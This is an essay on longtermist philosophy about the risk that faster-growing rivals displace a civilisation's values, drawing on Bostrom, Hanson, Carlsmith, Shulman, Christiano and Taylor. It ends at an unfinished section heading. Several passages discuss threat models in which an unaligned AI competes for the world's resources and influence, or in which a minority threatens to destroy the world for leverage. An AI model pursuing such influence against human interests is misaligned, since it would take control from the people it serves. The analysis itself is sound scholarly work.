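# The Risk That Future Competitors Displace a Civilisation's Values, and Why It Is Hard to Estimate

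## What it means for a civilisation's values to be displaced

The displacement of values is a problem in longtermism, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how present choices affect the far future. Any civilisation that cares about more than its own growth uses some of its resources for other things, and a rival that puts those resources into growth instead may come to own most of what there is. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how likely this is and whether a civilisation should act now to prevent it.

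Suppose a civilisation spends half its income on music, friendship, curiosity and the care of its old people, and reinvests the rest. It then meets an equally wealthy neighbour that reinvests everything. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the neighbour's wealth doubles twice in the time the civilisation's doubles once. By the time the civilisation is 32 times as rich as it was, the neighbour is 1,024 times as rich, and the civilisation's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about 3 per cent, although no one has stolen anything from it. These figures are only an illustration, and a real gap in growth could be far smaller.

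In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The holders of a value may lose what they own until they die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking, as in the case above. Bostrom considers this slow shrinkage a disaster too, because the faster growers use up space, sunlight and matter that the others would have put to better purposes. He also doubts that the slower growers could keep their original property forever if a much stronger neighbour could take it.

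The most extreme rival is a power-maximiser, an agent that values growth and control of resources for their own sake. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mostly called such agents "locusts", though he said he regretted the word because it implies a pest. Few real rivals would be so extreme. When a listener asked about half-locusts, Carlsmith answered that much the same reasoning applies to a gradual slide towards power-maximising.

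### Distinctive values

A civilisation's distinctive values are the things it cares about for their own sake and its rivals do not. This definition excludes the many things it values only as a means to something else, and much that its rivals also value for its own sake.

Much of what people defend as their values is a means to something else. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a discussion between the economist Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI. Grace said that she enjoys broccoli and would accept a change in that taste, but would not want to lose the underlying value of eating food she enjoys. Institutions can also be means to an end. Bostrom observes that most people value corporations and states only so far as these serve someone's welfare, and dissolve them without regret when they do not. A civilisation that replaced its parliament with a better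 way of settling disputes would lose nothing distinctive, unless it had come to love the parliament for itself.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard to watch over the children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent values. If a machine replaces the guard, the guard loses a job, but the parent's care still directs the work.

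It is often hard to tell which values are only means to deeper ones. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson accepts standard decision theory, in which agents revise their beliefs but never their preferences. People do take on new moral priorities within a lifetime, so on this theory those priorities must be subgoals that serve a deeper, fixed preference. One candidate he offers is the wish for respect from one's associates, though he suspects that few people would embrace it. If he were right, very little of what civilisations prize would count as distinctive. But his inference depends on how well the theory describes people, and a simpler reading is that people's deepest values sometimes change.

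Displacement also depends on what the rivals value. Grace told Hanson that she feared machines that just want to make a profit, and he replied that people already want profit. Such machines would differ from people in wanting nothing else. A civilisation and its competitors could share many values. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Millidge argues that many animals have affection, curiosity and anger at cheats because these help them cooperate and explore, so societies of competing machines might acquire something similar. His conditions include roughly equal power and repeated dealings between agents who remember one another. Where they hold, some form of kindness might survive under almost any successor, and the values at risk would be those that don't aid cooperation or exploration, perhaps music or leisure.

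A distinctive value may also put an agent at little competitive disadvantage, meaning that the agent loses little growth, speed or strength by holding the value or acting on it. A rival can still prevail over a civilisation whose values create no such disadvantage, but the cause would be something other than those values, such as luck or an earlier start.

### Displacement, extinction and value drift

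A civilisation's values are displaced when resources pass from agents who hold those values to agents who do not. Displacement differs from extinction. If an asteroid killed every person on Earth, nobody would be left to use the planet's metals and sunlight. After displacement, other agents use those resources, possibly with great skill, for ends the earlier owners did not share.

Value drift is a change in the values of an agent or a lineage without any rival taking over. Hanson lists examples from his own lifetime: parents now give their children much more attention, people accept homosexuality far more, and religion, patriotism and militarism have declined. Families and nations kept their houses and territory but used them for different purposes. Hanson finds this alarming because no one appears to choose such changes beforehand or evaluate them afterwards. Someone who welcomes the changes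 may call them moral progress, but they still count as value drift.

Conversion makes displacement hard to distinguish from a change of mind. If a more glamorous neighbour won over a civilisation's young people, every mine and power station could stay with the same families and still serve the neighbour's ends within two generations. Hanson notes that people often choose to switch cultures and then adopt the priorities that the new culture's admired members promote. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes of value typically come at the end of a fight between factions, after which the winners explain why everyone should be pleased with the result. To outsiders, the society seems to have changed its mind, even though the losing faction has lost the schools and the public treasury to people with other values.

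Competition can also change its survivors. Bostrom allows that some agents with richer interests might survive a struggle for resources only by losing those interests or permanently suppressing them to keep up. Powers that foresee defeat may start suppressing what they care about before any rival has overrun them.

One workable test for such cases is whether the change would have happened without the rival. If it would not have, an estimate of losses to competition should include it, even if no property has changed hands. A sacrifice that a civilisation chooses in advance to become more competitive is better counted separately, as a loss accepted to lower the risk, so that it isn't counted twice.

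### Who the competitors could be

Some competitors come from within the civilisation, as breakaway groups or descendants. Bostrom's main case begins with uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Some of the copies hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules that do each job better. Others prefer to do their own arithmetic and make their own decisions, and they lose ground because they are less efficient. Bostrom adds that preventing all new variants would not help if some members of the original population already wanted growth above all.

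Machine agents form another group. They displace values only when they, or whoever directs them, act on different ones, so outperforming people is not enough to make them competitors in this sense. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be wildly uncompetitive in the long run, but he treats that as a less fundamental problem than whether good values can compete. Many machines would also be descendants of the civilisation that built them, but they are listed separately because their values might range more widely. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) argues that human biology strongly biases people towards certain values and that AI systems need not share this bias. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, sees much less of a difference, because culture already makes people very pliable.

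Alien civilisations are also possible competitors. Nobody on Earth can influence what they value or when they start to expand, whereas a civilisation might prevent other rivals from arising or educate them. Carlsmith would not be surprised if no alien civilisation is close enough ever to matter.

### Selection

Values could be displaced through selection, in which whatever grows faster comes to make up more of the total, whether or not anyone intends it. A comment on Hanson's 2025 essay quotes three conditions for selection, variation, heritability and differential reproduction, which go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. For civilisations, this means that groups differ in what they want, their successors want roughly the same things, and some of these wants are associated with faster growth. If successors' wants were unrelated to their founders' wants, a fast-growing group would leave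 more successors, but its values would not become more common as a result.

The spread of farming shows that a civilisation's values can be displaced with little intention. As Garfinkel points out, no one decided that settled agriculture would increasingly supplant hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and social hierarchies stricter. He attributes most of the change to technology and economics, and thinks that shifts in values largely followed. He estimates that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. He says this is an intuitive judgement, but if it is roughly right, the available technology did much to determine which kinds of society emerged and lasted.

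Most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and living standards have risen for two centuries, so people alive today may feel no such pressure. Bostrom argues that human nature is out of equilibrium with its surroundings. People evolved to want sex and to want to raise children, not to have as many descendants as possible, and contraception lets them satisfy these desires while having few children. Human beings also reproduce slowly, whereas uploaded minds could copy themselves almost at once, and their population might double in days or less. Two centuries of rising living standards are therefore weak evidence that the values people live by today would survive such competition.

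Selection does not always end with a single winner. Millidge points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean but still include many species. One cause is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because other types evolve to counter it. This is good evidence against a future of identical agents, but weaker evidence that any particular value will last, since an ecosystem can stay diverse while most of its original members disappear. Selection can also be deliberate. The comment that quotes Lewontin's conditions uses the example of dogs, which meet all of them and have mostly become meek because breeders decide which animals reproduce.

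### What there is to estimate

The displacement risk, *r*, is the expected share of a civilisation's future resources that passes to agents with other values. It is the average share lost across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The chance that some loss occurs is a poor guide to *r*. A civilisation with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything has an *r* of 10 per cent, and so does one that is certain to lose a tenth of its resources, but the chance of some loss is 10 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second.

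Treating these two prospects as equally bad assumes that a civilisation's achievements increase in proportion to its resources. Someone who would be content with a single galaxy should much prefer the certain loss of a tenth of the resources. Bostrom's argument about lost opportunity counts against this preference, because he holds that every resource that goes to a fast-growing rival could have done some good.

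A share can also mislead because the total can grow. Bostrom concedes that agents who care about nothing of worth could still be beneficial on balance if they added more to the total than they took, as property-owning robots without feelings might. This matters most while there is still much to build or discover, because once everything within reach has an owner, a smaller share means a smaller amount.

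In one such estimate, a commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that conflict in space is defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take, at perhaps 80 per cent, and inferred that leaving power-maximisers wholly unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. This assumes that almost all value is lost if conflict is not defence-dominant and almost none if it is. The estimate also concerns value, whereas *r* measures resources, and the two agree only if the rivals do nothing worthwhile with what they gain. Carlsmith is unsure of that, because a world of power-maximisers would need great intelligence and might contain consciousness.

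A decision should depend on the avoidable risk, the part of *r* that a change of values or policy would remove. A large *r* does not by itself justify any action. Suppose that *r* is 30 per cent, of which 25 points come from older and larger rivals who would win whatever the civilisation did, and 5 points come from the competitive disadvantage of its values. A reform would remove those 5 points but sacrifice a tenth of what the civilisation cares about. If the civilisation keeps its values, it can expect 70 per cent of the resources at full worth. If it reforms, it can expect 75 per cent at nine-tenths of full worth, which is equivalent to 67.5 per cent at full worth. The reform is therefore a mistake, though it would seem worthwhile to anyone who believed that it removed the whole 30 per cent.

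A member of Carlsmith's audience made the same point about aliens. If power-maximisers with more resources already exist, a civilisation cannot beat them, so it may as well accept the likelihood of defeat and keep its values. For rivals created on Earth, Hanson uses human descendants as a baseline. He was responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would want strange things and kill everyone. Hanson objects that an argument with the same structure applies to any descendants changed by training or selection. If human descendants would come to hold values alien to ours anyway, the benefit of forgoing AI is only the difference between the two futures. The size of that difference depends on whether human nature keeps values stable, which is disputed.

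There are three views on what to do. Bostrom would restrain the competition through a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, so that sacrificing everything to growth no longer gives an advantage. Others would keep the values and compete anyway, because they think patient agents can first grow as fast as any rival and later use their resources for what they care about. A third group would change the values to suit the competition. Tim Tyler is among them, and he warns in *Handicapped Superintelligence* that a built-in duty to humans could handicap machines against aliens.

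## The view that competition must be restrained

The case for restraining competition is that, where no authority limits what rivals may do, a value survives only if it helps its holders compete. Carlsmith compares this to a demanding job that gives its staff just enough holiday to keep them working. He fears that consciousness could likewise survive only while it is useful, and that competition would eliminate it once unconscious workers could do the same job.

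The winners of a competition could displace what the losers valued without being hostile to it. Carlsmith argues that strong selection for power tends to separate power from traits that merely accompanied it. Friendship and curiosity may have helped people prosper so far, but if selection continues long enough, it might produce agents that do better without them.

A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that markets make people compete to give others what they want, so competition may reward goodness. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what agents want in proportion to their wealth. If most wealth has passed to agents that want only staples and paper clips, an efficient market will supply those.

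### Two scenarios of decline

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more worthwhile forms of life and will go on doing so. He thinks the past record is weak evidence for this view, because observers exist only on planets where life went well. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, every observer would still look back on a long history of success. Even if past progress had been inevitable, the trend could reverse.

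In his first scenario, uploaded minds outsource their mental functions to specialised modules. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so minds face pressure to standardise. Human-like minds would remain competitive only if the most efficient unit happened to be a bundle of abilities about as large as theirs. Bostrom allows that it might be, for instance if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module built to fit it, but he finds no compelling reason to count on this. The resulting society could be richer and more intricate than today's yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. He would consider this a catastrophe because none of the machines was conscious, not because they had replaced biological people.

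The workers in the second scenario may well be conscious, but they do nothing but work. Humour, love, games, art and parenting were adaptive in the human past, or came from traits that were, and Bostrom asks what reason there is to be confident that they will remain adaptive. The fittest life might be repetitive drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Population growth would make such luxuries harder to afford. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, while a population of freely copying minds can grow exponentially. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, and a mind that spent an hour a day on music might not earn enough to survive.

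These apparently useless pleasures might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and people may dance and write poetry partly to show off similar qualities. Bostrom is sceptical, because many such displays in nature serve sexual selection, and uploaded minds could reproduce without mates. An auditor who inspected a mind directly could also certify its abilities more efficiently than any display. Some extravagant signals also have little worth in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

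Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against treating the two scenarios as the default course, and his case for intervention applies only if they are. The scenarios are therefore a reason not to put the risk of displacement near zero, but they give little help in estimating how high it is.

### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, if they remain conscious and enjoy some things for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which devote everything to multiplying and so behave much like power-maximisers. He considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from these rivals.

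One option is to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors negligible, but new traits also emerge when minds learn, enhance themselves or recombine their modules, and nobody could foresee every result. Preventing this might require banning personal experiment and social change altogether. Even then, the people who already put growth first would remain, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

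The other way, which he prefers, is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most productive. It could leave most fitness-maximisers alone, because many would be harmless or useful, and act against those that threatened to leave less room for eudaemonic agents.

Bostrom offers three reasons why private spending on eudaemonic life might be too little without a subsidy, even though people already want it and could buy it for themselves. Powerful fitness-maximisers might rob other agents, openly or by influencing legislation. Some eudaemonic agents might have descendants who cared only about growth, and the eudaemonic population would dwindle unless as many changed in the other direction. Finally, a million people might all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, yet each might see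 that a personal contribution would make almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

A single country that introduced such taxes would produce less than it could, and neighbours that cared only about output would outgrow it, so the selection it had suppressed among its citizens would continue among states. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to any power with outside competitors and concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no rivals that could outcompete it. A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself.

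Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive without a singleton. In a general war over resources, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an ally, so some eudaemonic agents could end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. But a permanent alliance that enforces its own laws is in effect a singleton, and he would rather create one directly than through a war.

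The argument holds only if the subsidy makes a power meaningfully less competitive. If a power could let its citizens enjoy themselves while losing almost no growth, its neighbours would gain little by being stricter.

### A model of colonists at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) uses an economic model of space settlement to describe more exactly how competition might remove whatever diverts resources from competing. In the model, colonists spread outwards through "oases", which are concentrations of resources such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, builds an economy there, and launches more seeds towards other oases. The first to arrive owns the site, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from light years away. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in what they want, act independently and pass on their preferences.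 It also assumes that the process has continued long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

The central quantity is *G*, the expected number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next generation of sites:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the amount of resources the colony has built up by launch, minus those it must use however many seeds it launches. *C* is the amount needed to launch one more seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. If each hop covers a distance *x* and a generation lasts a time *T*, the frontier advances at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1.

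To see why, suppose that colonists at the front had *G* equal to 2. They could spend the surplus on faster or tougher seeds, or launch earlier with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. Any who did so would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until *G* fell to 1, when on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis would found a new colony.

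At that point no surplus remains for anything else. Hanson calculates that if the danger per light year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as good at penetrating space are worth a trillion ordinary ones, so a colony at the front would devote up to a million times the resources to each. A colony that held back a tenth of its resources for music would have to travel more slowly or leave fewer than one successor, and either way its line would disappear from the front.

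Colonists who keep their ancestors' preferences still try to catch up with the colonisation front, even when they are far behind it. Hanson concludes that selection would leave colonists who mainly value whatever it takes to stay at the front.

In Hanson's model, colonists use resources that support growth faster than a certain rate and mostly ignore the rest. He compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks standing. He suggests that starlight, the mass of stars and other slow resources might remain unused because projects to collect them take too long to yield a return. Colonists therefore need not consume most of the matter at a site, though Hanson does not calculate what percentage they would leave. By contrast, he expects only a very small share of the working capital that a colony has built to stay behind when the seeds leave.

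Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described what might happen to the remainder. Colonists at the front would have few luxuries, though they could still find happiness and nobility. Once an oasis was far behind the front, giving a tiny fraction of its resources to people who stayed would hardly slow the race, so selection against doing so would be weak. A few such settlers could fill the abandoned regions, defend them against later arrivals, and live in almost any way. So even in this model, harsh selection at the frontier need not make life harsh in the settled regions behind it.

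The assumptions may also fail. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that they would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that the hops in the model are short, so many generations pass and selection has time to work. If a civilisation sent probes directly to distant galaxies, few generations would pass, and internal competition might lead to different strategies.

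### Races that everyone regrets

Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition often mix up two problems that need different solutions. The first is a negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative would. An arms race is an example, since both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. In the second, agents with good values are at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything. He describes this as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that for any strategy a rival uses to gain lasting influence, agents with other values have an equally good one.

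Suppose, using invented figures, that two civilisations are racing to claim 100 galaxies. If both race at full speed, they burn 60 galaxies to go faster and keep 20 each, but if both slow down, they keep 50 each. Each prefers 50 to 20, even if one wants to fill its galaxies with happy people and the other with paper clips. Both therefore have good reason to sign a treaty, provided that each can check that the other is keeping it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is hard to do in practice, but hopes that better technology will make commitments more credible.

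Unlike the paper-clip civilisation, one that wants to consume resources as fast as possible would have no reason to accept the treaty. It values the 60 galaxies that the treaty would save only as something to burn. Promises and verification can't help, because the two parties have no shared loss to avoid. The same is true in an arms race with a rival that loves building weapons. Carlsmith says that cooperating with such an agent makes no more sense than cooperating with a leopard.

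Whether a rival would agree to a treaty depends largely on exactly what it values. A rival that wanted to control as much as possible in the end, and did not care how quickly, might also regret the 60 burned galaxies and accept one. Carlsmith concedes that it is something of a cheat to choose a rival that loves the very thing others hope to negotiate away. He takes this as a reason for hope, because competition may never produce a rival with exactly those values.

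Selection at the frontier is one way that support for restraint could disappear. Carlsmith gives the burning of the cosmic commons as a standard example of a negative-sum race. It is negative-sum at the start, because the first colonists want the galaxies for something other than the race. But on Hanson's model, the later colonists at the front are those who value staying there. The surviving racers could come to want the race that everyone regretted at first, so a treaty that was possible at the beginning might have no willing signatories later.

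Enforcement also gets harder with time. Early on, a rich and fast-growing home system can overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows, Hanson argues, threats and rewards from the centre no longer reach colonists who are moving away fast enough. In a March 1998 thread about the cosmic commons paper, Hanson told Wei Dai that the cost of catching colonists who had slipped ahead rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Agreement within one region would not be enough. Dai suggested a few days later that competing regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors fairly untouched, but Hanson doubted that this would last long. Any restraint would probably have to cover everyone and be in place before the first colonists left.

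### What restraint would have to forbid

If treaties cannot stop some rivals, the alternative is to ensure that they never arise or never grow strong. Carlsmith writes that this might involve banning the creation of power-maximisers and enforcing limits on space colonisation, reproduction, economic growth, technical progress and military build-up. He is openly uneasy about this approach, and likens it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that they would overthrow him.

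The list would be much shorter if power-maximisers were the only problem. One questioner proposed that everyone else could agree to forbid power-maximising and tolerate all other values. Carlsmith thought this would help if power-maximisers were the only problem, but said that one would first have to check every other way good values might be at a disadvantage. Some might need a different response. For example, a civilisation that has ordinary goals but lies freely can beat one that refuses to lie, and a ban on power-maximisers wouldn't prevent this.

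Some of these controls might be needed for other reasons. Carlsmith mentions technologies that could let a small group destroy everything, and a commenter on his talk gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. If it can be triggered on purpose, someone would have to police every inhabited place, whatever its inhabitants valued. Restraining power-maximisers would then require fewer extra controls than it first appears.

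Another questioner remarked that targeted limits on competition sound like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism. Carlsmith agreed that his first answer is similar, and that calling for the right mixture of freedom and control is a rather dull conclusion. But a democracy that regulates its markets can correct its mistakes and learn from other countries, while a permanent, universal order would have no other countries to learn from.

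### Tyranny

Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Rivals have helped limit such regimes. Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian states last only if each new set of leaders remains committed to the system. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would remove this dilemma, and the article calls movement towards one the great political danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could hardly escape a bad global state, whereas today some can move to another country.

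How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose a civilisation would lose half its future resources under competition, a tenth under a well-run singleton, and all of them under a tyrannical one. The singleton is then the better gamble as long as the chance of tyranny is below about 44 per cent. If competition would lose only a fifth, the limit falls to about 11 per cent. Carlsmith also warns against judging the policy by its ideal version, since people who call for more control tend to imagine it being exercised by those they would choose.

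A competent world government could be worse than an incompetent one, because an incompetent tyranny might at least collapse. Hanson had long worried that a world government would decay, commit civilisational suicide or forbid the colonisation of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he adds that he is more worried by one that works well but has bad values.

### Stagnation and selection inside a singleton

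A singleton could also decline for lack of competition. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points to nuclear power, where he says strong regulation greatly raised costs, and to the rise and fall of empires and civilisations throughout history. Empires are an imperfect guide because they all had neighbours. A singleton would have none, so it would be spared invasion, but nobody could take over if it failed. One speaker in the forum dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that organisations without rivals deteriorate until they are only just competent enough not to destroy themselves, and then two simultaneous crises bring them down. If so, a singleton might only postpone competition.

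Bostrom answers that a singleton could be minimal. It could permit novelty and experiment because it could still step in later if something threatened its constitution. This is a better design than a frozen society, but it works only if the government recognises a threat early and can still act on it, and a decaying government might do neither.

Selection would also continue among the singleton's own citizens, companies and departments. A department that seeks a larger budget for its own sake will tend to get one, and budget-seekers may eventually run the government. Carlsmith describes a general pressure of this kind, under which agents come to value useful things for their own sake. He asks whether a civilisation would have to shut down selection at every level, and what that would mean. Bostrom proposes redirecting selection with taxes, subsidies and a few bans. This could work only while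 the people who set the taxes remain loyal to the plan's purpose.

A government on Earth also could not supervise a colony a million light years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that any offspring must share that desire. Checks on new colonists would improve with technology until the probability of defection approached zero, and the singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until the method was ready. Yet he rejects the idea of preventing fitness-maximisers from arising partly because nobody can foresee what growing and learning minds will become, and the same uncertainty applies to colonists. His best defence is that preserving a single desire may be much easier than preserving a whole character, though it is unknown whether even that desire would survive millions of years of learning.

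### The dilemma of restraint

A questioner raised the hardest objection to this view with Carlsmith. A civilisation might preserve its values by limiting competition among its members, but eventually meet an alien civilisation that never limited competition. The first civilisation's restraint may have left it too weak to keep its territory.

Carlsmith accepted that a civilisation meeting fully grown power-maximisers would lose or get caught in wasteful arms races, because by then nobody could prevent the competition that mattered. He took some comfort from his guess that life is so rare that no one else is within reach.

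His answer shows a limit to the case for a singleton. Bostrom argues that a local power cannot protect values that slow its growth, because its neighbours will outgrow it. If aliens are within reach, a government of all humanity is a local power too, and his argument applies to it as much as to a single country. Restraint on Earth would then protect human values from human rivals and their machines, but it would not stop competition from elsewhere.

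But restraint need not make a civilisation weaker. Subsidising enjoyment slows its growth, but ending internal arms races and no longer burning galaxies for speed leaves it with more resources. Sandberg finds that when two groups within the same species race for the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can reach every target first. If something similar holds between species, a civilisation that had avoided waste might enter the contest stronger than one that had spent millions of years fighting itself.

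The time spent on setting up controls may also be only a small disadvantage. Sandberg calculates that, over a billion light years, a ship travelling near the speed of light can make up for a year's delay by going faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. Making up for a thousand years of preparation would require about a millionth. A permanent limit on growth or weapons would be a greater disadvantage if it were still in force when the aliens arrived.

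## The view that good values can compete on equal terms

A civilisation would have less need to restrain its rivals if it could keep its values and still grow as fast as they do. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that it could. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the other wants only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman concluded that the two would be almost equally competitive, because the first could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant galaxies within range, and spend its resources on happy lives afterwards.

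On this view, each civilisation would end up with about half of what both can reach. The power-maximiser's half is still a loss, but an unavoidable one, because the happier civilisation could not have won that half by changing its values.

### Why a patient civilisation might keep pace

Shulman's first reason is that instructions add very little mass to a probe. A self-copying probe needs engines, fuel, factories and a computer that stores enough knowledge of astronomy and engineering to build more probes wherever it lands. That knowledge might fill billions of gigabytes, and an order to build happy lives at the end might add a billionth to it. Because data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, he guessed that the order might slow travel by about a trillionth. The order could just instruct the probe to obey later messages from home, so it would not have to describe a happy life.

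The universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to reach them. The race to claim stars therefore ends after some billions of light years, before such a small handicap in speed can add up to much. If there were always more unclaimed stars ahead, even this handicap would eventually decide the race.

Shulman also argued that burning resources becomes less useful as space fills up. A power-maximiser might dismantle solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of catching up with the frontier. Early on, the happier civilisation would make similar sacrifices if burning one star system was likely to win it several others. Later there are fewer unclaimed systems to win, so it can burn less. It has no reason to burn the last galaxies it reaches, because there is nowhere further to go.

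Hanson, whose model of colonisation describes colonists who use up their resources to stay ahead, largely agreed in a comment. He wrote that a group that holds much of the early frontier can keep much of what is left at the end if it competes as hard as everyone else and waits to use each site until it is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

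Another commenter asked why anyone would build such probes when the distant happiness would not benefit the builders. Shulman answered that the first launches would require huge resources, and that few people would support replication for its own sake, but more would support probes that might also provide defence or send back knowledge.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a more general version of the idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with any values can match any strategy their rivals use to gain influence.

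The name comes from a proof in game theory about games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players have the same moves and an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof does not work for chess, because a player who must move is sometimes worse off than one who could pass.

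In Christiano's example, people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and able to gain influence as effectively, so they should expect to keep 99 per cent of the future. Christiano specifies that the influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Most ways of making money provide this kind of influence, since the same plan works whoever receives the money.

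The example rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor, also an AI researcher, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In the game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions and not on who the player is. If a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and knows its opponents' policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*.

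To prove this, Taylor divides the coalition into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and has each group independently follow the opposition's policy. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the opposition. These *k* equal shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opposition expects at most 1/*k*. If the coalition has 99 per cent of the players, *k* is 100 and the coalition can expect at least 99 per cent.

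The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities, because the coalition may not divide evenly into groups of the right size. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar into a pot that the others share. Two allies who choose different colours will profit at the expense of the other three, whatever those three do. If the game is rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, the majority of three can get at most half.

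A minority has no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone names a number and those who name the most popular one share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take almost everything. Her theorem is therefore reassuring for a civilisation that starts with at least half of the resources, but not for a small civilisation that meets a much larger one.

The condition that one knows the opponents' policy is also hard to meet. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund that has accidentally given a tenth of its money to a competitor. The fund could split the rest into nine funds that copy the competitor, but only if it can find out what the competitor is doing and has the skill to do the same. Taylor adds that how an agent should gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has, so it is unclear what copying would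 involve.

Christiano replies that people could find a rival's strategy by using the same planning methods the rival used, instead of watching the rival and imitating it. This avoids the problem of copying a first strike when it is already too late, but it goes beyond what Taylor proved. Christiano says that there is no clean argument for the assumption and that it is not really true. He treats it as an approximation good enough to start from, then looks for where it fails.

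### Threats and shared losses

Taylor's theorem does not apply if the players can destroy what they are competing for. Wei Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. The winner gets 3 points, and if both lose, the world is ruined and neither gets anything. If B wins, A still gets 2 points, because A would rather live in B's world than see the world ruined. B gets nothing if A wins, so B does not care whether A wins or the world is ruined.

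A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options, with the 60 per cent chance now in B's favour. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. A win is worth 3 points, so B would press the button, which is worth 1.8 to B, rather than pass, which is worth 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A, pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders, despite having the same options as B and moving first.

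Christiano gives a similar case in which agents with 1 per cent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. Those who hold the other 99 per cent cannot make the same threat if they care about the world's survival. He is unsure how serious the problem is, but thinks it could be major.

Dai's critics reply that the long-run contest is over a nearly fixed total of resources, because most of them are in distant galaxies that nobody can easily create or destroy. They allow for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. Christiano adds that a majority need not copy a dangerous minority if it can stop that minority instead. This answer is good if the threat requires a large and visible build-up, but weak if a small group could prepare in secret. Stopping the minority also brings back some of the restraint that this view was supposed to make unnecessary.

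### Values that are hard to hand on

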